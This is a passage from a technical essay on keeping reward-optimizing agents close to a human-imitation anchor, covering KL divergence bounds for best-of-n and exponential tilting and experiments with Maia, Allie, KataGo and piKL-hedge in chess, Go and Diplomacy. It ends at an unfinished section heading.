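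Training can also make a model diverge from the anchor more than its success rate requires. Dymetman built a toy language of three-token sequences, where a sequence succeeds if its first and last tokens match. Nine sequences succeed, and the anchor produced one of them about 35% of the time. He then trained a model that could see only the previous token, so it couldn't represent the ideal policy, which produces only those nine sequences and keeps the anchor's proportions among them. The trained model succeeded almost every time, but it put 97% of its probability on just three sequences at λ = 0.2 and on a single sequence at λ = 0.1. Models of the same type could stay much closer to the ideal policy, but they would succeed less often, and at small λ the objective favors success.

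### Best-of-n sampling

A simple way to trade divergence for reward is to draw n samples from the anchor, score them all and keep the best. This is called best-of-n sampling. It requires no training, and developers often use it with language models. Its divergence from the anchor is at most

*ln n − (n − 1)/n*

For n = 16 that is 1.84 nats.

The formula comes from ranking everything the anchor might produce from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank, while the best of n draws has density n × u^(n−1) at rank u. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the best draws gives the formula. The calculation assumes that the anchor never produces the same output twice.

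Hilton and Gao left that assumption implicit when they derived the formula in 2022, and several groups treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is an anchor with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can give the better answer every time, so its divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws. The formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when repeated outputs are unlikely, as with long answers to open questions. For a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?", it was well above the true value at about 20 samples.

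Mroueh extended the proof to cases where different outputs can earn the same reward, and to other distance measures. In the anchor-to-agent direction, the bound is n − 1 − ln n, or 12.2 nats for n = 16. This is much larger than the bound in the agent-to-anchor direction because best-of-16 almost never returns an output from the poorer half of the anchor's distribution.

Best-of-n uses its divergence efficiently. Beirami and colleagues show that its output beats a single draw from the anchor at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 94% for n = 16, and that the win rate is close to this limit when repeats are rare. By their formulas, drawing until a sample passes a fixed quality threshold needs 2.14 nats to reach the same 94%. In their examples, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate possible for its divergence.

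A later variant, soft best-of-n, picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to exp(reward/λ), which approximates the exponential tilt. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared ordinary best-of-n with a tilt computed over 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and reward followed the same kind of scaling law under both.

These figures assume a single choice among complete outputs. An agent that applied best-of-16 separately to each of 40 moves could diverge by up to 73 nats over the game. In chess the divergence would be far lower, because most positions have only a few plausible moves and the samples would repeat them.

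### Corrections are cheap and unfamiliar strategies are expensive

In a hypothetical 40-move game, only the move in one critical position affects the result, and the anchor blunders there half the time and loses. An agent that always avoids this blunder but otherwise copies the anchor never loses. Its divergence from the anchor is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, over the whole game, an average of 0.017 nats per move.

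Spreading the errors over several positions changes the result little. With five critical positions and a 20% chance of a losing blunder in each, the anchor gets through all five in 33% of games. Removing every blunder requires a divergence of 1.12 nats per game, or 0.028 per move. The agent's most likely move is the same as the anchor's in every position, so its top-1 accuracy is also the same. In both examples the divergence equals −ln p, where p is the anchor's chance of success. This is the smallest divergence possible for an agent that always succeeds.

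An anchored agent automatically diverges most in critical positions. As long as the square-root rule holds, its divergence in each position is about V/(2λ²), where V is the variance of Q there. If the anchor blunders 20% of the time and the blunder turns an expected score of 0.5 into 0, the variance is 0.04. In a quiet position where the moves differ by about 0.01, it is about 0.0001, so the divergence is 400 times as large in the critical position. The correction hypothesis relies on this argument about a few critical decisions.

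The divergence is low partly because of the direction in which it is measured. Cutting the probability of a blunder from 20% to 1% produces a divergence of 0.18 nats in the agent-to-anchor direction and 0.43 in the anchor-to-agent direction, the one tree search approximately penalizes. Removing the blunder completely would make the anchor-to-agent divergence infinite, so an agent with that penalty will always keep a small chance of blundering.

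Errors in mathematics can be similarly local. When a language model failed a problem twice, Rao and colleagues gave it the failed solution and the right answer and had it write a corrected version, which could match the original up to the critical error. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, to prefer the corrections. It averaged 22.2% on five mathematics tests, against 20.7% after training on correct solutions found among 16 attempts. The difference is small, but the corrections also took far less computation to produce.

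A strategy that is unlikely under the anchor at every step produces a large divergence. If each of its 40 moves has an anchor probability of 1%, following it to the end produces a divergence of 40 × ln 100, or 184 nats. An inequality in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* implies that following it in only half of all games still produces at least 91 nats. At ordinary penalty weights, the reward from a game scored from 0 to 1 can't offset that much divergence. Going from certain loss to certain victory adds only 1 to the reward, so an agent with λ = 0.1 will accept at most 10 nats for it. The agent would follow this strategy only if λ were below about 0.005.

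A strategy's divergence from the anchor depends on how many of its decisions are unlikely given the earlier ones. If a surprising opening leads to moves that look natural to a human player, only the opening adds to the divergence. For example, if one move has a probability of 1% and the anchor would play the other 39 anyway, the total is 4.6 nats. The divergence becomes prohibitively large only if the strategy keeps looking wrong to people after it is under way.

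If the anchor gives an action zero probability, any policy that gives it positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the anchor. The exponential tilt multiplies the anchor probability by a factor, so the action's probability stays at zero however large the reward. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the general result that any distribution at a finite KL divergence from a baseline gives zero probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the baseline.

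This limit also applies only to the agent-to-anchor divergence. An agent that copies the anchor 80% of the time, and otherwise plays a move the anchor never plays, has an anchor-to-agent divergence of only 0.22 nats. In practice, tree search itself hinders such moves, because it multiplies the bonus for exploring a move by the move's probability under the guiding policy.

Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that many correct answers are too unlikely for a language model to produce in a realistic number of samples. An agent that learns from its own attempts can't reinforce a success it never produces. The lowest probability of success it can learn from in practice is therefore well above zero, and depends on how many attempts the developers can run.

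Within that limit, they found that reinforcement learning raised a small model's first-attempt success rate on hard graph-coloring puzzles from 12% to 96%. By the success-rate bound, that improvement requires a divergence of at least 1.87 nats per answer. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, the original model also solved them all, so training had mainly made existing solutions more likely. Across all their tests, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the original had never solved, and failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once.

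An action can have a low probability under the anchor even if people often take it. Jessicata's 2016 post *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* gives the example of a person and a machine that can both solve Sudoku, where the machine can't solve it the way the person does. An imitation model trained by that machine would nearly always fill in the grid wrongly, so correct solutions would have a tiny probability under the anchor. The penalty would then discourage correct solutions, even though people produce them all the time.

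### What the formulas leave to experiment

The best value of the anchored objective is λ × ln Z, where Z depends only on how much probability the anchor assigns to actions of each value. That distribution is enough to calculate the whole curve of reward against divergence. Mathematically, it can take almost any form.

People might choose moves with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(a)/T) for some constant T, so that they choose better moves more often and their errors are a kind of noise. Tilting such a policy gives another of the same form with a smaller T. The agent would keep people's ranking of the moves and follow it more consistently, so it could become much stronger without ever changing its most likely move. At the other extreme, people could share a mistaken idea of good play and rank the best moves near the bottom. Every large gain would then require a large divergence from human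 play.

Jacob and colleagues have some evidence that human probability and value are related in chess. They varied how much weight the search gave to the human policy, where a lower setting gives more influence to the estimated value of a move. The setting that best predicted people's moves was 5 for players rated 1100 and 1500, and 2 for players rated 1900. Stronger players therefore seem to differ from weaker ones in roughly the direction of the tilt. The result covers amateur players and a search of 50 explorations per move, so it doesn't show what happens beyond the best human play. If a superhuman move typically has an anchor probability of one in ten, playing it with certainty adds 2.3 nats of divergence, compared with 9.2 for a move as rare as AlphaGo's move 37. An agent that needs a move that rare every few turns no longer plays like a human.

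## Chess and Go: copying human players, then adding search

The tradeoff between reward and divergence from human play is easiest to measure in chess and Go. The anchor policy is trained to imitate millions of recorded human games, the reward is the result of the game, and one setting in the tree search controls how far the agent moves from the anchor.

### Imitation alone

The original Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained on the games of Lichess players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) tested the set against people, always using the network closest to the opponent's rating. Maia played slightly better than opponents rated around 1100, performing at a rating of 1251, but much worse than opponents rated around 2500, performing at 2138.

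Maia has no network for 2500-rated players, so missing data could explain the second result. Results from Allie, a program by Zhang and colleagues, suggest that missing data is not the full explanation. Allie learned from 91 million blitz games (usually three to five minutes per side), sampled so that every rating level was about equally common, and it takes both players' ratings as input. Set to play at its opponent's level without search, it performed at 1134 against the 1100 group and at 2136 against the 2500 group.

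The sources disagree about the rating at which the shortfall begins. Jacob and colleagues estimate from the public ratings of Maia's Lichess accounts that Maia1900 is hundreds of Elo weaker than the players it imitates. In the blitz games of Zhang and colleagues, Maia and Allie without search roughly matched opponents rated below 2100. The two estimates involve different opponents and time limits, which may explain the disagreement. Maia clearly fell short against opponents rated above 2400, scoring only 12.5%.

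The averaging mentioned earlier can lift a model above the weak players it copies. Suppose 60% of players at some level find the right move in a position, and the rest split evenly among four mistakes. An imitation model that has learned these probabilities makes mistakes as often as the players do. But its most likely move is the right one, so it can improve by choosing likely moves more often. The usual method is to lower the *temperature* T, which changes each probability from τ(a) to a value proportional to τ(a)^(1/T). At T = 0.5, the probability of the right move rises from 60% to 90%, with a divergence of 0.23 nats from the original model. As T approaches zero, that probability approaches 100% and the divergence approaches 0.51 nats.

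*Transcendence*, a 2024 paper by a different group, showed this effect in a transformer trained on human chess games. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the model played at a higher level than the games it learned from when it was sampled at a low temperature.

Lowering the temperature produces an anchored policy, the exponential tilt from the previous section with the logarithm of a move's popularity in place of its value. It therefore improves play only where the popular move is also the good one. If 60% of players fall into a trap and 40% see through it, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share that falls in to 69%. Strong players' hardest decisions are probably more like this trap, since the tempting move fails for a reason that takes calculation to find.

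Allie's results fit that account. When Zhang and colleagues had Allie always play its most likely move at a 2500 setting, its performance against 2500-rated players rose from 2136 to 2260, closing only about a third of the gap to 2500.

A network can play much better chess than this without search. In 2024 work cited by Zhang and colleagues, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on a chess engine's evaluations, and these networks reached grandmaster level without searching during play. So the lack of search alone doesn't explain why networks that imitate humans are weaker. Networks seem to learn less about which moves are good from records of human moves than from an engine's evaluations.

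Models have also kept getting better at predicting human moves. On one set of 884,049 blitz positions, the nine Maia networks matched 51.6% of human moves, their successor Maia-2 matched 52.0%, and Allie without search matched 55.7%. Maia-3, from *Chessformer*, reached a record 57.1% with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. It treats the 64 squares of the board as its units of input and learns how they relate through the ways pieces move. It also receives the seven previous positions, which the first two Maias did not. Recent moves reveal a player's plan, and *Chessformer* found that this history raised accuracy substantially, but that going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain.

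*Chessformer* tests Maia-3 as a predictor. Its results on playing strength belong to another network of the same design, which learned from engine games.

### How tree search holds an agent to a human policy

At each position on a path, Monte Carlo tree search picks the move with the highest value of

*Q(a) + c_puct × τ(a) × √N / (n(a) + 1)*

Here Q(a) is the average result the search has found after move a, τ(a) is the move's probability under the human model, n(a) is the number of times the search has explored the move, and N is the total number of explorations from that position. The constant c_puct sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for moves that people are likely to play and that the search has not yet explored much.

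Each exploration of a move lowers its bonus, so another move comes out on top next time. After many rounds, all the moves still in contention have nearly the same total. If C is that common total and π(a) is the share of explorations that went to move a, rearranging gives

*π(a) ≈ λ × τ(a) / (C − Q(a)), where λ = c_puct / √N*

The same formula gives the best policy for an anchored agent whose objective subtracts λ for each nat of anchor-to-agent divergence. Shifting a little probability onto move a changes this objective at a rate of Q(a) + λ × τ(a)/π(a). At the best policy, the rate is the same for every move, since otherwise the agent could gain by shifting probability from one move to another. Calling this common rate C gives the formula above. The search's rule for dividing explorations therefore approximately solves the anchored problem, even though the search never calculates a divergence.

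Jacob and colleagues put a plus sign in front of the divergence, but the derivation requires a minus sign, since a plus would reward the agent for leaving its anchor. Their main text also describes λ as growing with √N, but the usable formula is in their appendix, λ = c_puct × √N / (k + N), with the constant k set to zero in the experiments. With 50 explorations, one of which goes to the starting position itself, N is 49 and λ is c_puct divided by 7. A c_puct of 2 therefore gives a λ of 0.29.

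These values are on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. They are half as large on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier.

The formula also implies that longer searches keep play less close to the human policy. With c_puct fixed, a hundred times as many explorations make λ ten times smaller, so a setting that produces human-like play after 50 explorations may not do so after 5,000.

This example applies the search to the three-move position from the previous section, with the same human probabilities and expected scores, and assumes that the search learns a move's true value as soon as it tries the move. At c_puct = 2, about 21 of the 49 explorations go to the knight move and 28 to the pawn push, which gives an agent-to-anchor divergence of 0.07 nats. At c_puct = 0.5, about 8 go to the knight move and 41 to the pawn push, and the divergence rises to 0.43 nats.

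The queen sacrifice, the best of the three, gets no explorations under either setting. The search scores an untried move at about the average of the others, and the sacrifice's human probability of 1% gives it too small a bonus to be explored. At c_puct = 2, the search would first try it after a little more than 100 explorations. If the search had started with the sacrifice's value, the formula would have given the move 44% of the probability. The penalty itself would therefore allow unusual moves, and a short search keeps an agent away from them mainly by not exploring them enough to find their value.

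### Where the gain is free and where it begins to cost

Jacob and colleagues varied c_puct with 50 explorations per move. In chess, they used Maia1900 as the anchor and predicted the moves of 1900-rated players. In Go, they trained an imitation model on about 73,000 professional games from 1900 to 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. The same human-trained networks evaluated every position, so the search used no engine knowledge. The Elo figures below are converted from the score against the model without search.

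| Chess (Maia1900) | λ | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Score against plain model | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | 1.440 | – | – |
| c_puct = 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72.2% | 166 |
| c_puct = 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 79.5% | 235 |
| c_puct = 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88.0% | 346 |
| c_puct = 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92.2% | 429 |
| c_puct = 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94.4% | 491 |

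| Go (professional games) | λ | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Score against plain model | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 57.8% | 1.388 | – | – |
| c_puct = 10 | 1.43 | 58.1% | 1.362 | 73.2% | 175 |
| c_puct = 5 | 0.71 | 58.3% | 1.359 | 80.5% | 246 |
| c_puct = 2 | 0.29 | 58.5% | 1.362 | 87.6% | 340 |
| c_puct = 1 | 0.14 | 58.1% | 1.391 | 94.6% | 497 |
| c_puct = 0.5 | 0.07 | 57.1% | 1.478 | 96.4% | 571 |

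In both games, lowering the setting to about 2 makes the agent around 340 Elo stronger than the plain model and better at predicting human moves by either measure. At 1, the chess agent is 429 Elo stronger than plain Maia1900, and its cross-entropy is 0.003 higher, which is within the margin of error. The Go agent gains 497 Elo at that setting, also with no measurable increase in cross-entropy.

After that, the cross-entropy added per Elo point rises quickly. In chess, lowering the setting from 2 to 1 adds 83 Elo and 0.025 nats of cross-entropy per move, or about 33 Elo per 0.01 nats. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 adds 62 Elo and 0.086 nats, or about 7 Elo per 0.01 nats. In Go, the corresponding rates are about 54 and 9 Elo. At 0.5, the chess agent is 0.089 nats per move further from 1900-rated players than plain Maia is, or 3.6 nats over a 40-move game.

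Search starts to reduce accuracy sooner when the model imitates weaker players. Adding search to Maia1100 raised its accuracy at predicting the moves of 1100-rated players from 51.1% to 51.3% at best, and a setting of 0.5 lowered it to 47.4%. Maia1500's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 52.9% at best and fell to 50.1% at the same setting. Beginners miss much of what even 50 explorations reveal, so an agent that uses this information soon stops playing like a beginner.

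Search also describes human play better in longer games, because people calculate more when they have time. Among 1900-rated players, the best setting improved accuracy by 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 points in ten-minute games, and 2.2 points in games of 15 minutes with 15 seconds added per move. The last figure comes from few games and has a margin of error of about half a point.

The tables are limited in what they can show because the cross-entropy figures and the game results come from different versions of the policy. Search sometimes never explores the move a person played, as with the queen sacrifice, and the cross-entropy is then infinite. Jacob and colleagues therefore calculated cross-entropy from a smoothed policy, which solves the anchored problem exactly for the values the search had found. The unsmoothed agent played the games. The two should behave alike on common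 moves, but the unsmoothed agent leaves out some rare human moves entirely.

Part of the gain at the weaker settings also comes from less random play. The match games used a temperature of 1, at which the plain model sometimes samples a poor move. When both sides used a temperature of 0.3, the score at c_puct = 10 fell from 72.2% to 62.4%, or from 166 to 88 Elo. At c_puct = 2, the score barely changed, from 88.0% to 86.1%, so less random play explains little of the main result.

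The third problem is that a lead over a program may shrink against people. Allie allows a rough check, because Zhang and colleagues also gave it a fixed search of 50 explorations per move. With that search, its performance rose by 182 Elo against 2500-rated people, from 2136 to 2318, and by 46 against 1100-rated people. Allie is a different model with its own search settings, so these numbers can't be used to correct the table, but they suggest that 346 overstates how much Elo the same search would gain against people.

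Search does not always improve prediction, either. In the study of 16 historical champions described earlier, it lowered accuracy by 19 points, a far larger loss than any in these tables. Search anchored to human play can be human-like, but whether it is depends on the setting.

### Searching longer where people think longer

Strong players play obvious moves at once and stop to calculate when a position is critical. Allie copies this pattern. It predicts a person's move, how long they would think, and who will win. In its adaptive version, the number of explorations is proportional to the predicted thinking time, with an average of 50. A position with three times the average predicted thinking time gets about 150.

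For a few weeks, Zhang and colleagues ran several versions of Allie and the combined Maia on Lichess, where 2,412 people played 7,483 blitz games against them. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and compared each program's performance with the average rating of its opponents.

| Program | Average gap from opponents' rating | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated | Performance against 2500-rated |
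|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most likely move at 2500 setting | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 explorations per move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Against 2500-rated players, adaptive search gained 392 Elo over no search and 210 Elo over a fixed search with the same total computation. Neither kind of search made the agent match fewer human moves. Both matched 55.9%, compared with 55.7% without search, and for players rated 2300 and above, the adaptive version matched more moves than the version without search.

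The comparison between the fixed and adaptive versions is some of the best evidence for the correction hypothesis. Both had the same anchor, average number of explorations and accuracy, but the adaptive version, which explored more in difficult positions, was much stronger. Most of the available gain seems to come from a few decisions. By the formula for λ, extra exploration also weakens the penalty for departing from the anchor in those positions. If c_puct stays the same, four times the explorations halve the penalty weight. Allie explores least where people move quickly, so it stays closest to its human model there.

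The theoretical minimum divergence for this improvement is small. Allie's expected score against a 2500-rated player is 11% at a rating of 2136 and 54% at 2528. By the success-rate bound from the previous section, that change requires a divergence of at least 0.56 nats per game, or 0.014 nats per move over 40 moves. Allie's actual divergence from its plain version may be much larger.

Allie also imitates how long humans think and when they resign. The correlation between its predicted thinking times and the real ones is 0.70. It resigns in 86% of the positions where the human player resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player did not.

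Many opponents felt they were playing a person, but others complained of blunders late in the game and long pauses when only one move made sense. These impressions are hard to interpret because everyone knew they were facing a program. The late-game complaints also don't fit the data, since that is when Allie predicts human play most accurately.

### Human probabilities with superhuman values

The experiments so far used human games both for the anchor and for judging who is ahead. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program that learned through self-play, uses separate sources for the two. In July 2024 the project released a second network, which KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes as trained on a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of all ranks and periods.

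Amateur Go ranks run from about 20 kyu, for a beginner, up to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 9 dan. A user can set the network to imitate players at any of these ranks, or professionals from any year between 1800 and 2023.

Used alone, this network has the same weakness as Maia. According to its documentation, it matches a given rank most closely when it samples moves at full temperature with no lookahead, but it starts to fall short somewhere in the middle or upper dan ranks. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* compares its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" (reading is the Go term for calculation). Earlier networks trained on human games had also hit this limit, reaching 4 or 5 dan on a Go server without search, according to the announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*.

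To get stronger play in a human style, KataGo's guide recommends choosing moves at random with probability proportional to

*human probability × exp(utility / 0.5)*

This is the exponential tilt with a λ of 0.5. The setting, humanSLChosenMovePiklLambda, is named after piKL, the algorithm Jacob and colleagues developed for Diplomacy. Utility combines the chance of winning with the expected margin, and half a unit corresponds to about 25 percentage points of winning chances. A move that loses half a unit keeps 37% of its weight relative to a move that loses nothing. At a λ of 0.1, it would keep less than 1%.

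The utilities come from a search by KataGo's normal, superhuman network. The guide explains that the human-trained network is a poor source for them because its estimates of who is winning reflect how people behave, including their habit of resigning or playing badly after a setback, and because the records it learned from contain wrong ranks and games by cheats. The guide also suggests spending about half of the explorations on moves that people are likely to play, without letting those explorations affect the overall evaluation. An ordinary search would neglect many of those moves as bad, and the formula needs an estimate of how bad a human move is to weigh it properly.

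KataGo's recipe raises the probability of a rare move much less than tree search would if the search knew the move's value. At the recommended λ, a move like AlphaGo's move 37, with a human probability of 1 in 10,000, would rise to about 2.7 in 10,000 if it improved the chance of winning by 25 percentage points over every other move. Even if the move turned a certain loss into a certain win, the agent would play it only about once in 180 such positions, ignoring any bonus for the margin of victory. The recipe makes an agent stronger by suppressing human mistakes, and it hardly ever produces a move that people would not consider.

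A user can get even stronger play by lowering the temperature, reducing λ or letting the search choose more of the moves. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* includes a ready-made configuration of this kind, based on 9-dan players, and describes it as "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman)" with a nontrivial bias toward human style. This is a developer's impression, and the release notes give no match results or prediction scores for the configuration.

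### Do strong players resemble weaker players plus search?

If strong players choose roughly what weaker players would choose after more calculation, then search makes an agent play more like a stronger human. Divergence from the anchor would then overstate how inhuman the agent has become.

The earlier finding that search improved Maia's predictions most for players above its training group gives some support to this. *Matilda* tests it more directly, at the top of the rating range. It takes the 16 moves with the highest probability under Maia-3, evaluates each with the chess engine Stockfish, and feeds the probabilities and evaluations to a small network. The network learns to raise or lower each move's probability to fit the moves strong players made. Before training, it makes no adjustments and reproduces Maia-3 exactly, so any improvement comes from what it learns.

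On blitz games by people rated 3000 or more on Lichess, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1% and cross-entropy fell by 18.5%. Giving the model the player's identity added only another 0.2 points of accuracy. The next table also includes the slower games. Its last column isolates the effect of Stockfish's evaluations by comparing two smaller training runs that differ only in whether they used them.

| Players' rating | Cross-entropy reduction, full system | Reduction due to Stockfish, smaller runs |
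|---|---|---|
| 2500–2600 | 0.5% | – |
| 2600–2700 | 0.6% | – |
| 2700–2800 | 0.6% | – |
| 2800–2900 | 4.3% | 2.3% |
| 2900–3000 | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| 3000 and above | 21.9% | 9.6% |

The sudden rise at 2800 is partly an artifact. Below that rating, only the slower games, which made up a few percent of the positions, had engine evaluations, so the system had almost no extra information for improving on Maia-3. But the rise from 2.3% to 9.6% within the evaluated range is evidence that stronger players' moves depend more on calculation. The version without engine evaluations gained only about 0.5%, which rules out extra training data as the main cause. Replacing Stockfish with the self-play engine Leela gave nearly the same results below 3000 and a somewhat smaller gain above that rating.

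Stockfish's evaluations improved predictions most, by 41%, in positions where Maia-3's preferred move failed tactically and the player avoided it. That figure overstates the support for the theory, because selecting positions where the player saw the problem guarantees that the engine's evaluations will be useful. The evaluations made predictions worse in another group of positions.

Cheating is a more serious worry at this level. Before filtering, 76 to 98% of the positions from players rated 3000 and above came from accounts that were run by engines or that Lichess had flagged for breaking its terms. *Matilda* removed these accounts and kept 105 elite players, and it predicted 91% of them better than Maia-3 did. Any undetected engine users among them would inflate this result, because engines are good at predicting other engines.

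A replication in Go used KataGo's human-trained network as the base and a KataGo search for the evaluations. Search improved predictions by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, when players had no superhuman program to consult or learn from. The improvement was 2.2% for professionals in 2025, which is statistically indistinguishable from the earlier figure. It was about zero for strong amateurs, even at 7 dan and above. All of these comparisons had search evaluations throughout, so missing data doesn't explain the difference between amateurs and professionals.

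*Matilda* also found that Maia-3's 16 candidate moves included the one a person played 99.9% of the time for players rated 2500 to 2800, and 99.7% of the time for those rated 3000 and above. This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because 16 candidates may cover a large part of the legal moves. *Chessformer* uses 20 as a conservative estimate of the average number of legal moves in a position. The figures do show that even elite players almost never choose a move from the very bottom of the model's ranking.

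So calculation accounts for part of what makes strong players different, but it is an overstatement to call them "weaker players plus search". Maia-3 receives the players' ratings, so the base policy in *Matilda* is already meant to model the first choices of strong players. The experiment shows that adding calculation to a strong player's intuition gives a better model of that player, but not that adding it to a club player's intuition would do as well.

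Older research on expertise suggests it would not. *Matilda* cites the psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players, and William Chase and Herbert Simon, who attributed the masters' advantage to perceiving the right moves. The prediction scores partly support these findings. On the same test positions, better imitation raised accuracy by 5.5 points between the first Maia and Maia-3, while search added 0.2 points to Allie. A good imitation model seems to capture much of what calculation would have contributed, and search adds more only for players at the very top.

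The choice of anchor therefore matters. Search can correct a weak player's tactical errors, but an agent anchored to that player will still consider the weak player's moves first. An agent anchored to a stronger player starts with better candidate moves, so it can reach the same strength while diverging less from its anchor.

### Whether any of these agents passed the best people

None of these experiments showed an agent to be both human-like and stronger than the best human players. Jacob and colleagues tested their Maia1900 and Go agents only against the same models without search. The Go agent gained 340 to 500 Elo over a model trained to imitate professionals, but such models start well below the professionals they copy, so the gain does not establish superhuman play.

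Allie played people and, with a Lichess rating of 2528, played about evenly with opponents stronger than more than 99% of the site's players. Zhang and colleagues call this grandmaster strength, which is generous, since the grandmaster title requires an official rating of 2500, not a Lichess one. The best Lichess players are rated above 3000, and a program rated 2528 would score about 6% on average against one of them.

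*Matilda* predicts human moves, so it succeeds when it plays like a 3000-rated person. Its network combines a human anchor with superhuman evaluations, as KataGo does, but it is trained to reproduce what people played, including their mistakes.

KataGo's 9-dan configuration comes closest to a counterexample. It combines a human anchor near the top of the amateur scale with evaluations from a superhuman network, and its settings let the search outplay the anchor. Settling the question would require playing it against top professionals, or against programs whose strength relative to professionals is known, and measuring its cross-entropy on fresh professional games at the same settings. If it won while predicting professionals about as well as the plain human network does, the range in which search adds strength with little or no loss in predicting human moves would extend past the best human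 play. The tables from Jacob and colleagues make that plausible for the first few hundred Elo above an anchor, but their anchors were too weak to test it.

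## Diplomacy and Hanabi: games that need partners

A strong move in chess or Go works even if the opponent doesn't understand it, but in a game with partners, a good move can fail because a partner misreads it. An agent that drifts away from human play may therefore lose reward.

Suppose two players each choose one of two signals and score a point only if their choices match, and that 90% of people choose the first signal. An agent that trains with copies of itself will settle on either signal by chance, because both give the copies a perfect score. If it settles on the first, it scores 90% with people and diverges from them by 0.11 nats, compared with 10% and 2.3 nats if it settles on the second. Longer training won't help, because self-play contains no information about which signal people use.

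In games that need partners, unlike in chess, self-play is not guaranteed to produce an agent that does well with people, even with unlimited computing power. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call language the clearest example. Agents that invented a language from scratch would almost certainly not arrive at English, so they would do badly with an English speaker.

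DORA, a Diplomacy agent from 2021, learned by self-play without human data and became superhuman in a two-player version of the game. In the full seven-player game, it did very well among copies of itself but poorly among human-like agents. The same research found that two agents trained equally well in separate runs can each look very weak among copies of the other, because they have settled on incompatible ways of playing.

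### The two games

In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centers. A player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, all players write their orders privately and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can hold, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's. The players start with similar forces, so an attack usually needs someone else's support. But alliances break, because only one player can win. In the *no-press* variant, players can't talk and have to show their intentions through their orders.

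If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of their supply center count, divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. The seven scores add up to 100%, so an average player gets 14.3%.

Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards that only the partner can see. Together they try to lay down cards in five colors, each in order from 1 to 5. Each card scores one point, for a maximum of 25. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to give a hint, which points out every card of one color or number in the partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Tokens are scarce, so players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. One pair might take a hint about a single red card to mean "play this now", while another might take it to mean "don't discard this".

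### How piKL-hedge plans a turn

In Diplomacy, players choose their orders at the same time without seeing each other's, and Monte Carlo tree search can't find optimal play under those conditions. Jacob and colleagues therefore built piKL-hedge, which adds an anchor to the older hedge algorithm. Hedge plays a turn against itself many times and shifts probability toward the actions that would have done well.

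The first step is to reduce the number of options. A unit has about 26 legal orders on average, so a player with ten units has more than 100 trillion combinations. A model trained to imitate human players generates up to 30 likely actions for each player, and the search considers only those. An action is a full set of orders for all of a player's units.

In the second step, a value network trained on human games estimates each player's final score from each position that could result after one turn. The search looks no further ahead than that turn.

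The algorithm then repeats the turn 512 times. In each round, it draws one action for every player from that player's current policy. For each of a player's candidate actions, it calculates what the player would have scored against the actions drawn for the other six, and updates a running average, Q(a). The player's next policy is proportional to

*exp((Q(a) + λ × ln τ(a)) / (κ + λ))*

where τ is the imitation model and κ is a number that shrinks toward zero as the rounds go on. With λ at zero, this is ordinary hedge. With λ above zero, the formula approaches the exponential tilt of the anchor as κ vanishes. The agent's final policy is the average of its policies over all rounds.

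For example, suppose people choose one action 60% of the time and another 2% of the time, and the rarer one would raise the player's final score by 3 percentage points. At λ = 0.1, the agent still chooses the common action about 22 times as often as the rarer one. At λ = 0.01, it chooses the common action 1.5 times as often, and at λ = 0.001 it practically always chooses the rarer one. Q(a) also changes from round to round as the other players' policies change, so an action that relies on an ally's support loses value if the ally turns out to prefer something else.

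Jacob and colleagues proved a limit on how far the final policy can move from the anchor:

*KL(π‖τ) ≤ (R/T + D) / λ*

D is the largest possible reward, T is the number of rounds, and R is the regret, or how much more the best fixed policy would have earned over those rounds, penalties included. With suitable settings, R/T goes to zero and the limit becomes D/λ. An agent can always copy the anchor and incur no penalty, and departing from the anchor can gain it at most D, so a penalty larger than D would outweigh any gain.

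The guarantee is weak in practice. Diplomacy scores run from 0 to 1, so the limit at λ = 0.1 is 10 nats per turn. An agent could stay within this limit while always choosing an action that has a 1 in 22,000 chance under the anchor. At λ = 0.001 the limit is 1,000 nats, which rules out almost nothing. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the agent stays close to human behavior.

### How much the anchor adds

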